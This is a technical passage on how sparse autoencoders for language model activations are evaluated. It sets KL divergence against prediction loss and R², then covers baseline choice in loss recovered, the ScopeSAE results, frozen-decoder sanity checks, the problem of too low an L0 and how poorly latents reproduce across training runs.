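5. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

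One comparison uses the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position it is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes every possible next token into account. If the original model gives token v the probability P(v), and the model running on reconstructions gives it Q(v), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

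The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies SAEs to a transformer that models patients' disease histories. It reports the KL divergence, averaged over positions, alongside the FVU.

The loss and the KL divergence can give different results. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the original model and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the reconstruction. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.69 both times, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide damage, because improvements on some tokens cancel harm on others. KL divergences can't cancel, since none is negative.

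If the original model had generated the text itself, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Real text follows some other distribution T, and then

expected rise in loss = KL(T‖Q) − KL(T‖P)

The change in loss can be negative, because a reconstruction may happen to move the model's predictions closer to real text. The loss then falls even though the reconstruction has changed what the model does.

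### Loss recovered and its baseline

Papers often convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activations with uninformative values, usually zeros. The score is 1 if the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged and 0 if they increase it as much as the ablation does.

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the reconstructions and 13 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 0.909, even though the reconstructions reduce the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%. The score is high because zeros raise the loss so much. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of 10.8, which is lower than the loss with zeros in this example.

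On the same scale, a rise of 0.3 in loss would give a score of 0.973. A gap of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which is almost seven times as large.

Replacing activations with zeros is a poor baseline partly because it removes their constant part as well as the part that varies with the text. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, Sun and colleagues found that setting the massive activations to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their averages did almost no harm. If replacing every activation with the mean gave a loss of 6 in the example above, an SAE that always returned the mean would recover 1 − 4/11 of the loss, or 0.64. With the mean as the baseline, that SAE would score 0 and the one in the example would score 0.75. R² also gives an SAE credit for reproducing the mean if its denominator doesn't subtract the mean from the activations.

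The baseline can also reverse a comparison between layers. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The reconstructions raised the loss more at layer 1 (0.099) than at layer 2 (0.075), but loss recovered was also higher at layer 1 (0.987 versus 0.983). Layer 1 scores higher because replacing its activations with zeros does more harm. The published figures imply that doing so raised the loss by about 7.6 at layer 1 and 4.4 at layer 2.

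It is better to report the original loss and the loss with reconstructions, along with the KL divergence per token, because readers can't work out the two losses from the loss recovered score. If they also have the ablated loss, they can calculate the score themselves.

### Why equal errors can do unequal harm

Let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error for one activation, and let g be the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. For a small error,

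ΔL ≈ g·δ

If g is (0.01, 1), an error of (0.5, 0) raises the loss by about 0.005 and an error of (0, 0.5) raises it by about 0.5. Both errors have a squared length of 0.25, so they have the same effect on R².

An error that points against the gradient lowers the loss, so these first-order effects partly cancel over many tokens. The KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is already at its minimum when the error is zero. For small errors it is approximately

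KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is a matrix, called the Fisher information, that describes how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. Squared error is δᵀδ, which is the same expression without F or the factor of ½. Ranking SAEs by R² would be equivalent to ranking them by KL divergence only if the model were equally sensitive in every direction.

The variance of the activations matters because it determines where an SAE can gain the most R². Suppose that one direction has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity (its entry in F) of 0.001, and that a second has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2:

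| | Squared error in direction 1 | Squared error in direction 2 | R² | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.001 |
| SAE B | 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.1 |

SAE B misses the second direction entirely. That direction supplies only 1% of the variance, so SAE B still has the higher R², but its KL divergence is 100 times as large. A similar mismatch could explain why R² and prediction loss ranked SAEs differently in the results from the Pythia research log and from residualized SAEs.

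### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Gurnee ran SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small on 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens. For each activation, Gurnee chose a random point as far from the activation as its reconstruction was. The random points therefore had the same squared error and R² as the reconstructions.

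The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did. Depending on the layer, their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, and the gap in loss increase was similar. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that SAE reconstructions tend to be too short. Shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect, and correcting the length of the reconstructions did not help. The second was that errors built up over a passage, since SAE errors on different tokens may be related and the random ones were not. When Gurnee replaced only the activation of token 32, the reconstruction's KL divergence at that position was still more than twice that of a random point.

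Another possible explanation, which Gurnee listed first, was that the random points were an unfair comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but the random errors pointed equally in all directions, including many that might have little effect on the model. One reply to the post suggested that SAE errors might be especially harmful even if the SAE had learned the right directions, because small mistakes in the latents' values would move the activation along the directions to which the model is most sensitive. Another reader ran a smaller version of the test on the first two layers and found that random changes to GPT-2's first attention output had a very large effect, so the result did not hold everywhere.

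Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE error and added it to the original activation. In one version the two activations were real ones from other text, and in the other they were random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. The two versions had similar effects, and their KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but worse at some other layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the later work as showing that Gurnee's effect disappears, which is slightly stronger than these results support.

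SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as ordinary differences between activations of the same length, which makes it less likely that training produces unusually damaging errors. Squared error is still an unreliable measure of harm, because errors of equal length can have very different effects depending on whether their directions are realistic or uniformly random. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this original finding of Gurnee's.

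*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different experiment, which moves an activation step by step towards a target and records where the model's output changes fastest. The fastest change came at about step 41 on average when the target was a real activation or an SAE reconstruction, and at about step 52 when it was a random vector. The model responded to reconstructions much as it did to real activations, with a small systematic shift.

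When Lee and Heimersheim scaled SAE errors to different lengths, the KL divergence usually stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The approximations above therefore can't replace a substitution test when the errors are large. For ordinary SAEs, errors of the same length also raised the KL divergence more if the SAE had a lower L0.

R² understates the quality of end-to-end SAEs. Their training minimises the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstructions, which puts little pressure on them to reconstruct parts of the activation that don't affect the output. They generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, moving an activation along their error directions had little effect up to a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations.

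### How much of the error is linear

Errors also differ in how they depend on the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained.

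An error can be a linear function of the activation for simple reasons. If an SAE has no latent for some feature direction, it leaves out the activation's component along that direction. If every reconstruction is 10% too short, the error is a tenth of the activation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this does not explain the result. If it did, the cosine similarity between the predicted errors and the activations would have been close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

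Engels and colleagues measured the remaining, nonlinear part of the error by adding the predicted linear error back to each reconstruction and calculating how much of the variance was still unexplained. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, this amount stayed roughly constant while the number of latents increased by orders of magnitude. Wider SAEs had a higher R² because their linear error was smaller. If this pattern continues, adding latents at a fixed L0 can raise R² only up to a limit. A stronger search for the best latent values reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

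The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. New SAEs trained on it had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for SAEs trained on the linear part.

Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to see which part harms the model. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. Squared error was therefore a fair guide to harm in this comparison. But each part combines errors in thousands of directions, so the two could do similar harm on average even if individual directions differed greatly.

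This experiment is also a reason to be cautious about raising R² by other means. Adding a linear map alongside the SAE would improve both R² and the prediction loss, but the map would carry information past the latents without explaining it, so the scores would measure the combined system rather than the latents.

An SAE's error can matter much more for a particular task than for the average loss. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines a circuit in Gemma 2 2B, a set of components that together make a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause. Removing the circuit's error terms from the residual stream destroyed the model's performance on this task. If the harm came from the linear part of the error, a larger SAE might fix it by learning the missing features.

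### Predicting the joint effect of several latents

The substitution test replaces a whole activation, but researchers also remove or strengthen individual latents and may assume that the effects of these changes add up. The decoder sums the latents' contributions, but the model's later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the model's behaviour may not add up.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of individual latents on a model's behaviour add up in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed the contributions of different subsets, and measured a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They fitted an additive model, with one effect per latent, to 256 subsets and used it to predict the behaviour for 128 others. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the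 share of the variation in behaviour that the best additive model can't explain.

They then compared FVU and SAR as predictors of two kinds of mistake, using six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Sign error is how often the sum wrongly predicts whether removing a subset strengthens or weakens the behaviour. Selection regret is how far the subset that the sum ranks best falls short of the truly best one. These are the rank correlations:

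| Correlation between | Copying a name | Subject–verb agreement | Identifying an indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU and sign error | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| SAR and sign error | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| FVU and selection regret | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| SAR and selection regret | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

The FVU barely predicted these mistakes. Its strongest correlation with them, −0.114, accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks and has the wrong sign, since worse reconstructions went with slightly fewer mistakes.

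The design makes this result less surprising than it looks. Ma and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so retaining all 16 latents gave back the original activation exactly. The model therefore never ran on a reconstruction, and a large error could not directly harm its behaviour. SAR also has an advantage because it comes from the same kind of additive fit whose mistakes it is supposed to predict. The correlations show that FVU does not measure whether effects are additive, but they are not evidence that it fails to measure how well a model runs on reconstructions.

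In the same paper, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, using a rotation that kept their total, and therefore the reconstruction and R², the same. But the median SAR was higher for the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.120 for the mixtures and 0.022 for the SAE's own latents. R² can't distinguish these two ways of dividing up the same reconstruction, although the effects are much easier to add up in one than in the other.

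### ScopeSAE and reconstructions that lower the loss

Zeng and colleagues' ScopeSAE reconstructs activations less accurately than an ordinary TopK SAE, but the model has a lower loss with these reconstructions than with its original activations. For each token, ScopeSAE chooses one layer between 3 and 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and replaces the activation there with a reconstruction from an SAE shared by all these layers. It chooses the layer by multiplying each layer's activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the activation contributes to predicting that token.

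The main results, with 64 active latents, include a comparison with RouteSAE, which trains a separate component to choose the layer:

| | Normalised squared error | Change in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, layer 11 | 0.13 | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | +0.11 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | −0.20 | 495 |

The error here is a fraction of each normalised activation's squared length, so it is similar but not identical to the FVU. The KL figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, because the setting Zeng and colleagues give for their KL calculation divides by the number of passages rather than the number of tokens. If so, the KL divergence per token is about 0.97 for ScopeSAE and about 0.21 for TopK.

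Zeng and colleagues argue that the high error and KL divergence are not signs of a bad reconstruction. In their view, the SAE removes parts of the activation that are perpendicular to the prediction gradient, and this sharpens the prediction. As evidence, they split the error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then added each back to the reconstruction:

| Activation given to the model | Loss |
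|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the parallel part of the error | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular part of the error | 4.108 |

This shows that leaving out the perpendicular part lowers the loss, but not that this part is irrelevant to the prediction. A change perpendicular to the gradient has no first-order effect on the loss, so if the first-order expansion held, restoring that part would leave the loss almost unchanged. Instead, restoring it raised the loss by 0.33. Evidently, the changes are too large for the expansion to hold, and the SAE has removed something that strongly affects the output.

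The part of the error parallel to the gradient shows how poorly squared error measures harm. The average cosine similarity between the error and the gradient was about 0.01, so this part made up about a ten-thousandth of the squared error. But restoring it lowered the loss by 0.111, a third as much as the perpendicular part raised it.

ScopeSAE uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which could leak information about the answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The loss still fell by 0.206, so a leak is not the main explanation, at least for this model. Choosing the layer is not enough by itself to lower the loss, which rose by 0.081 when they applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately on each layer.

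The most informative results separate the tokens that the original model predicted correctly from the others:

| | Layer chosen with the correct token | Layer chosen with the model's own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top prediction was right | −0.438 | −0.469 |
| Model's top prediction was wrong | +0.144 | +0.167 |

These figures and the overall change in loss imply that the model's top prediction was right for about 59% of tokens. The reconstruction makes the model more confident where it was already right and slightly worse where it was wrong. The average improves mainly because the gain on the tokens it got right is about three times as large as the harm on the tokens it got wrong. Zeng and colleagues also describe this as sharpening. But a more confident model behaves differently from the original, and someone using the SAE to study the original would want to reproduce its uncertainty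 as well as its correct predictions.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the SAE's decoder further to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07. They take this as evidence that the improvement in loss depends on directions the decoder had learned from prediction-relevant activations. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The improvement may itself have been a departure from the original model's behaviour, so training the SAE to imitate that behaviour removed it.

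The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that ScopeSAE only removes noise. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the loss fell by 1.15, almost four times the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. It is hard to believe that noise alone was hiding such better predictions in this small model's activations. The original models may have been doing unusually badly on the test text. If the loss figures for Llama come from the same text, its original loss was about 3.98, which is high for a model whose top prediction is right 59% of the time. Both models are instruction-tuned, which can make a model's probabilities less suitable for ordinary web pages, and a change that partly corrected them would lower the loss. Sharpening or flattening the original model's probabilities with a single temperature setting would help test how much of the gain comes from such a correction, and it would take little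 compute.

ScopeSAE is a worse copy of the model's activations than the TopK SAE by both squared error and KL divergence, but it would rank first by the change in loss alone. KL divergence is therefore the better test of whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and a fall in loss needs as much scrutiny as a rise. Squared error and KL divergence don't always give the same ranking, since RouteSAE has a larger squared error than TopK but a lower KL divergence.

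## Whether a high score means the right features were found

A high R² at a low L0 does not by itself show that an SAE has found the network's own features, because several very different dictionaries (sets of latent directions) can often reconstruct the activations well with so few latents. Researchers often treat it as evidence because a sum of a few dozen directions should not come close to an activation with thousands of numbers unless the network built the activation from those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) call this inference a fundamental premise of SAE evaluation and test it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

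### Why different dictionaries can fit the same activations

Suppose activations contain a strong signal along a direction v, and u is a direction perpendicular to v. To reconstruct a signal of 10v, an SAE can use one latent along v with a value of 10. It can also use two latents, 0.8v + 0.6u and 0.8v − 0.6u, each with a value of 6.25. The parts along u cancel and the parts along v add up to 10. Both solutions are exact, and changing the angle between the two latents gives infinitely many more.

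Delisle and Tan use this argument to explain how SAEs represent PC1. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, and k = 64 easily allows a second one. But an L1 penalty favours using one latent, because the latent values then sum to 10, compared with 12.5 for two.

An SAE can also score well while merging features that occur together. If two features always appear on the same tokens and in the same proportion, one latent for their sum can reconstruct both perfectly with a lower L0 than two separate latents. If they appear together only most of the time, the gain in sparsity from merging them may still outweigh the reconstruction error on the exceptions.

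More training data does not always lead an SAE to the right features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. One is identifiability, which means that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same directions, apart from their order. The example with u and v violates this condition. Korznikov and colleagues add that older dictionary learning theory already gave reasons for doubt, because finding the best dictionary is NP-hard and there may be more than one.

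### PCA, clustering and random data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs, which had 64 active latents, with PCA and an adaptive version of PCA, each using 64 components. The SAEs reconstructed the activations better than either method but still missed up to a third of the content variance.

Ordinary PCA is a weak baseline because it uses the same 64 directions for every token, while the SAE can use a different set for each. For GPT-2, the SAE had 3,072 latents, which allows about 2⁴⁴⁴ different sets of 64. The choice of set can therefore carry up to 444 bits of information about a token, in addition to the 64 values. This could give an SAE a higher R-squared than PCA even if the SAE's directions were not features of the model.

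Clustering represents each activation by a single cluster centre, with no scaling, much like an SAE with an L0 of 1 whose latents can only be on or off. In Heimersheim's corrected results, it still explained about as much of the variance as basic SAEs did. Few people would call the cluster centres the model's features, since each one stands for a whole type of activation and does not divide it into parts.

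Heimersheim also reported that clustering explained 70–85% of the variance in random data, but called the result tentative and said the code hadn't been checked. The figure is plausible if a few directions accounted for most of the data's variance, as they do in real activations. If the data varied equally in all 512 of Pythia-70M's dimensions, even 16,000 clusters could explain only about 4% of the variance in new samples. McCann's high scores for SAEs on random noise are firmer evidence that R² can be high when there are no sparse features to find.

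*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers. A random transformer still receives real text, so its activations reflect which tokens occur and which occur together. An SAE could find real structure in them, but that structure would come from the text, not from training.

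### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a random positive strength. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. This threshold is strict but reasonable, since a feature's best match among 3,200 random directions would typically be about 0.4.

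Every feature was equally common in one version of the test, while in the other the frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The table includes Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups can also reconstruct the activation.

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
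| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although both had an R² of about 0.67. When feature frequencies had a long tail, both had an R² of 0.71 and they recovered 297 and 225 features respectively, almost all of them among the most common.

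Common features supply most of the variance, which helps explain the long-tailed result. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 58% of the variance and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that entire half and lose less than 0.01 of R². If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they accounted for more than 98% of the variance. Finding a rare feature barely raises R², even though that feature can matter a great deal to someone looking for, say, signs of deception.

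The test with equal frequencies is the more serious failure, because no feature in it is too rare to affect the score. An R² of 0.67 also leaves a third of the variance unexplained, even though the artificial activations have an exact sparse solution and recovering it perfectly would give an R² of 1. Korznikov and colleagues call 0.67 reasonably good because their SAEs on real activations score about 0.8.

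A real SAE's R² could fall well short of 1 even with the correct directions, so TopK's near-perfect recovery of the directions does not guarantee a near-perfect R². Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 20 active features together shift the reading of every other latent by about 0.5. An active feature typically has a reading of about 1, and if the encoder took the dot product with each true direction, dozens of the 3,180 inactive features would by chance have a higher reading than that.

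The text of the paper gives no R² for TopK with equal frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the score separated the one success from the three failures. In another experiment, which reports both R² and recovery, Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with related features, at k = 20 and k = 100. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest latents. At k = 20, R² and recovery ranked the four types in the same order, from TopK (0.897 and 0.644) down to Matryoshka (0.773 and 0.309). Across all eight SAEs, the rank correlation was 0.98, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two SAEs whose R² differed by 0.002.

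On that dataset, R² was therefore excellent for ranking the SAEs by how much they had recovered, but poor for judging how much any of them had recovered. BatchTopK at k = 100 had an R² of 0.891, which most researchers would welcome on a real model, but its average similarity to the true features was only 0.489.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues next turned to real activations and asked how well an SAE can score if training is not allowed to change some of its weights. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three restricted versions:

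- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They scored each SAE on reconstruction and on several tests of its latents. In the probing tests, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from one latent or from five. In causal editing, researchers change latent values to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

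| | R² | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, nearly matching the fully trained SAE's 0.90. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results, including an R² of 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.85 with full training.

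Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong for any single baseline, because the near-equal scores in their summary come from different baselines. The 0.73 for causal editing is from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.69 for probing is from the frozen decoder, whose R² was only 0.57. The soft-frozen SAE did clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents.

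The gap in R² between 0.852 and 0.785 is also larger than it looks, because the unexplained variance rises from 14.8% to 21.5%, an increase of 45%. In Llama-3-8B the increase was 54%. The fully trained SAE had a significantly higher R² in all 30 comparisons (two types of SAE, three layers and five baselines), and no other measure in the table was as consistent. One reason is that R² was more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, while that of the probing scores was often 0.03 or more.

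R² was the best of these measures for detecting that something had interfered with training. But a researcher who saw only the soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.785 would have no reason to suspect that its directions had stayed close to random ones.

#### How random the baselines are

A soft-frozen direction is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction fixes 64% of its squared length, and training determines the other 36%. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero. This rules out a close match, but a latent could still point partly towards a feature and become active on the right tokens.

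Ordinary training may not move the directions much further, at least at first. In one JumpReLU run, R² had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most directions were still close to where they started. It was 0.82 after 10%, when cosines to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8, and 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose well from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

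The frozen decoder is a cleaner test because its random directions stay fixed during training. It has as many latents to choose from as the trained SAE, so it measures how much R² comes from that choice alone. It scored 0.570 with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations, and 0.430 with uniformly random directions. Training the directions removed about two-thirds of the error left by the covariance-matched set. Learned directions clearly improve reconstruction, but they could do so by fitting the activations better in some general way, without being the model's features.

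The high probing scores of an SAE with a frozen decoder are less surprising. Chanin points out that sparse probing depends only on the encoder, which learns freely in this baseline. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a trained encoder finds nothing meaningful.

The frozen encoder tests that more directly. Its single-latent probing accuracy is 0.638, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the number of latents, because some of 73,728 random directions will line up with a given concept by chance. The frozen encoder did much worse on automated interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

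None of this proves that the trained SAEs found the wrong features. Two SAEs can have similar scores because both failed or because the test cannot distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. Korznikov and colleagues say in a later version of the paper that their findings are a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure. Readers could then compare the SAE's R² with the baselines' scores, which is more informative than comparing it with zero.

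### When L0 is too low, the wrong dictionary can win

The frozen baselines have a lower R² than a trained SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a worse problem, in which the correct dictionary has a lower R² than an incorrect one. This happens when the features are correlated and the SAE has fewer active latents than the data has active features.

A small example with two perpendicular features shows why. Each feature has a strength of 1 when present and appears on 40% of tokens, usually together with the other. The SAE can use only one latent per token. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mixed dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces the other latent with (0.6, 0.8), which includes some of the first feature.

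| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 1 | 0.04 |
| First only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.048 |

The variance is 0.48, so R² is 0.375 for the correct dictionary and 0.90 for the mixed one. Both have an L0 of 0.5. When both features are present, the correct dictionary has to leave one out, while the mixed latent reconstructs most of both. However, the mixed latent also reconstructs some of the first feature when only the second is present, and it responds to a blend of two concepts.

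If the SAE can use two latents when needed, the correct dictionary reconstructs every token perfectly, with an R² of 1 and an L0 of 0.8. The mixed dictionary can reach only 0.925, because latent values can't be negative and so can't cancel the unwanted part of the first feature. R² is therefore higher for the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low and higher for the right one when L0 is correct.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that training moves an SAE towards the mixture. Its smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away and added some of the first feature to each of the other four latents.

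When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, training instead mixed a negative amount of it into their latents. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a negative component for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together. Most pairs of topics rarely appear together, so a low L0 could contaminate many latents this way.

A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although their latents hardly resembled those features. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features together, but many latents were still correct, whereas the mixing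 affected every latent at an L0 of 5.

Comparing SAEs by their sparsity–fidelity curves can favor the wrong one. If a new training method recovered the true features, its curve could lie below that of an ordinary SAE at every L0 under the true value, and researchers would reject the method. Matching L0 makes the comparison fair by giving each SAE the same budget of active features, but it doesn't help if that budget is too small for the correct answer.

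The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from the decoder. If each latent stands for one feature, most latents should have almost no overlap with an arbitrary activation. A latent that mixes several features overlaps with every activation that contains any of them. The method computes the dot product of each activation with each latent's decoder direction, sorts the results and takes a value far enough down the list to be past the latents that should be active. In the 50-feature experiment, this value was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true L0 of 11.

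The average cosine similarity between pairs of latents also indicates whether a dictionary has the right features. In the two-feature example, it is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the mixed one. On Gemma-2-2B, the first method selected the L0 at which SAEs performed best at sparse probing. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

That conclusion depends on how closely language models resemble the toy models, where all features are perpendicular and the SAE has exactly one latent for each. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test had 32 times as many features as dimensions. When all the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none of them, even though their target L0 was correct. The right L0 may be necessary for finding the right features, but it is not enough when the features overlap heavily.

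### Training runs that agree on the score and disagree on the latents

If a high R² meant that an SAE had found the network's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same high score should have nearly the same latents. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Delisle and Tan report that on Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other run. At similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more alike across runs than TopK SAEs were.

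Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison on ten models and counted a latent as shared if some latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They also ranked the latents by how much deleting each one raised the model's prediction loss. In the five models with the clearest effect, which included GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 47–63% of all latents were shared, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones were, and a researcher would probably study those first.

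The cause is the ambiguity in the example with u and v. PC1 is so strong in these models that each run builds it from several latents that are only partly aligned with it, and each run uses a different set. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% were shared between runs. Deleting one tile does a lot of damage because its component outside PC1 no longer cancels those of the other tiles. In four models, removing only that component caused 88–100% of the average harm from deleting the whole latent. A high importance score therefore partly reflected how the SAE had divided up PC1. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents were shared.

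An experiment on GPT-2 shows how little of this R² can detect. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of latent values to their TopK SAEs and trained five runs at each of four strengths:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents shared between runs | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| L0 | 64.00 | 63.47 |
| Content FVU | 0.1394 | 0.1387 |

Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed, while the most important latents went from almost entirely different to almost entirely the same. Another attempted fix, initializing one latent along PC1, raised sharing from 5.5% to 68% but also raised the median content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165. Anyone choosing between those two sets of SAEs by content reconstruction would have picked the less reproducible set.

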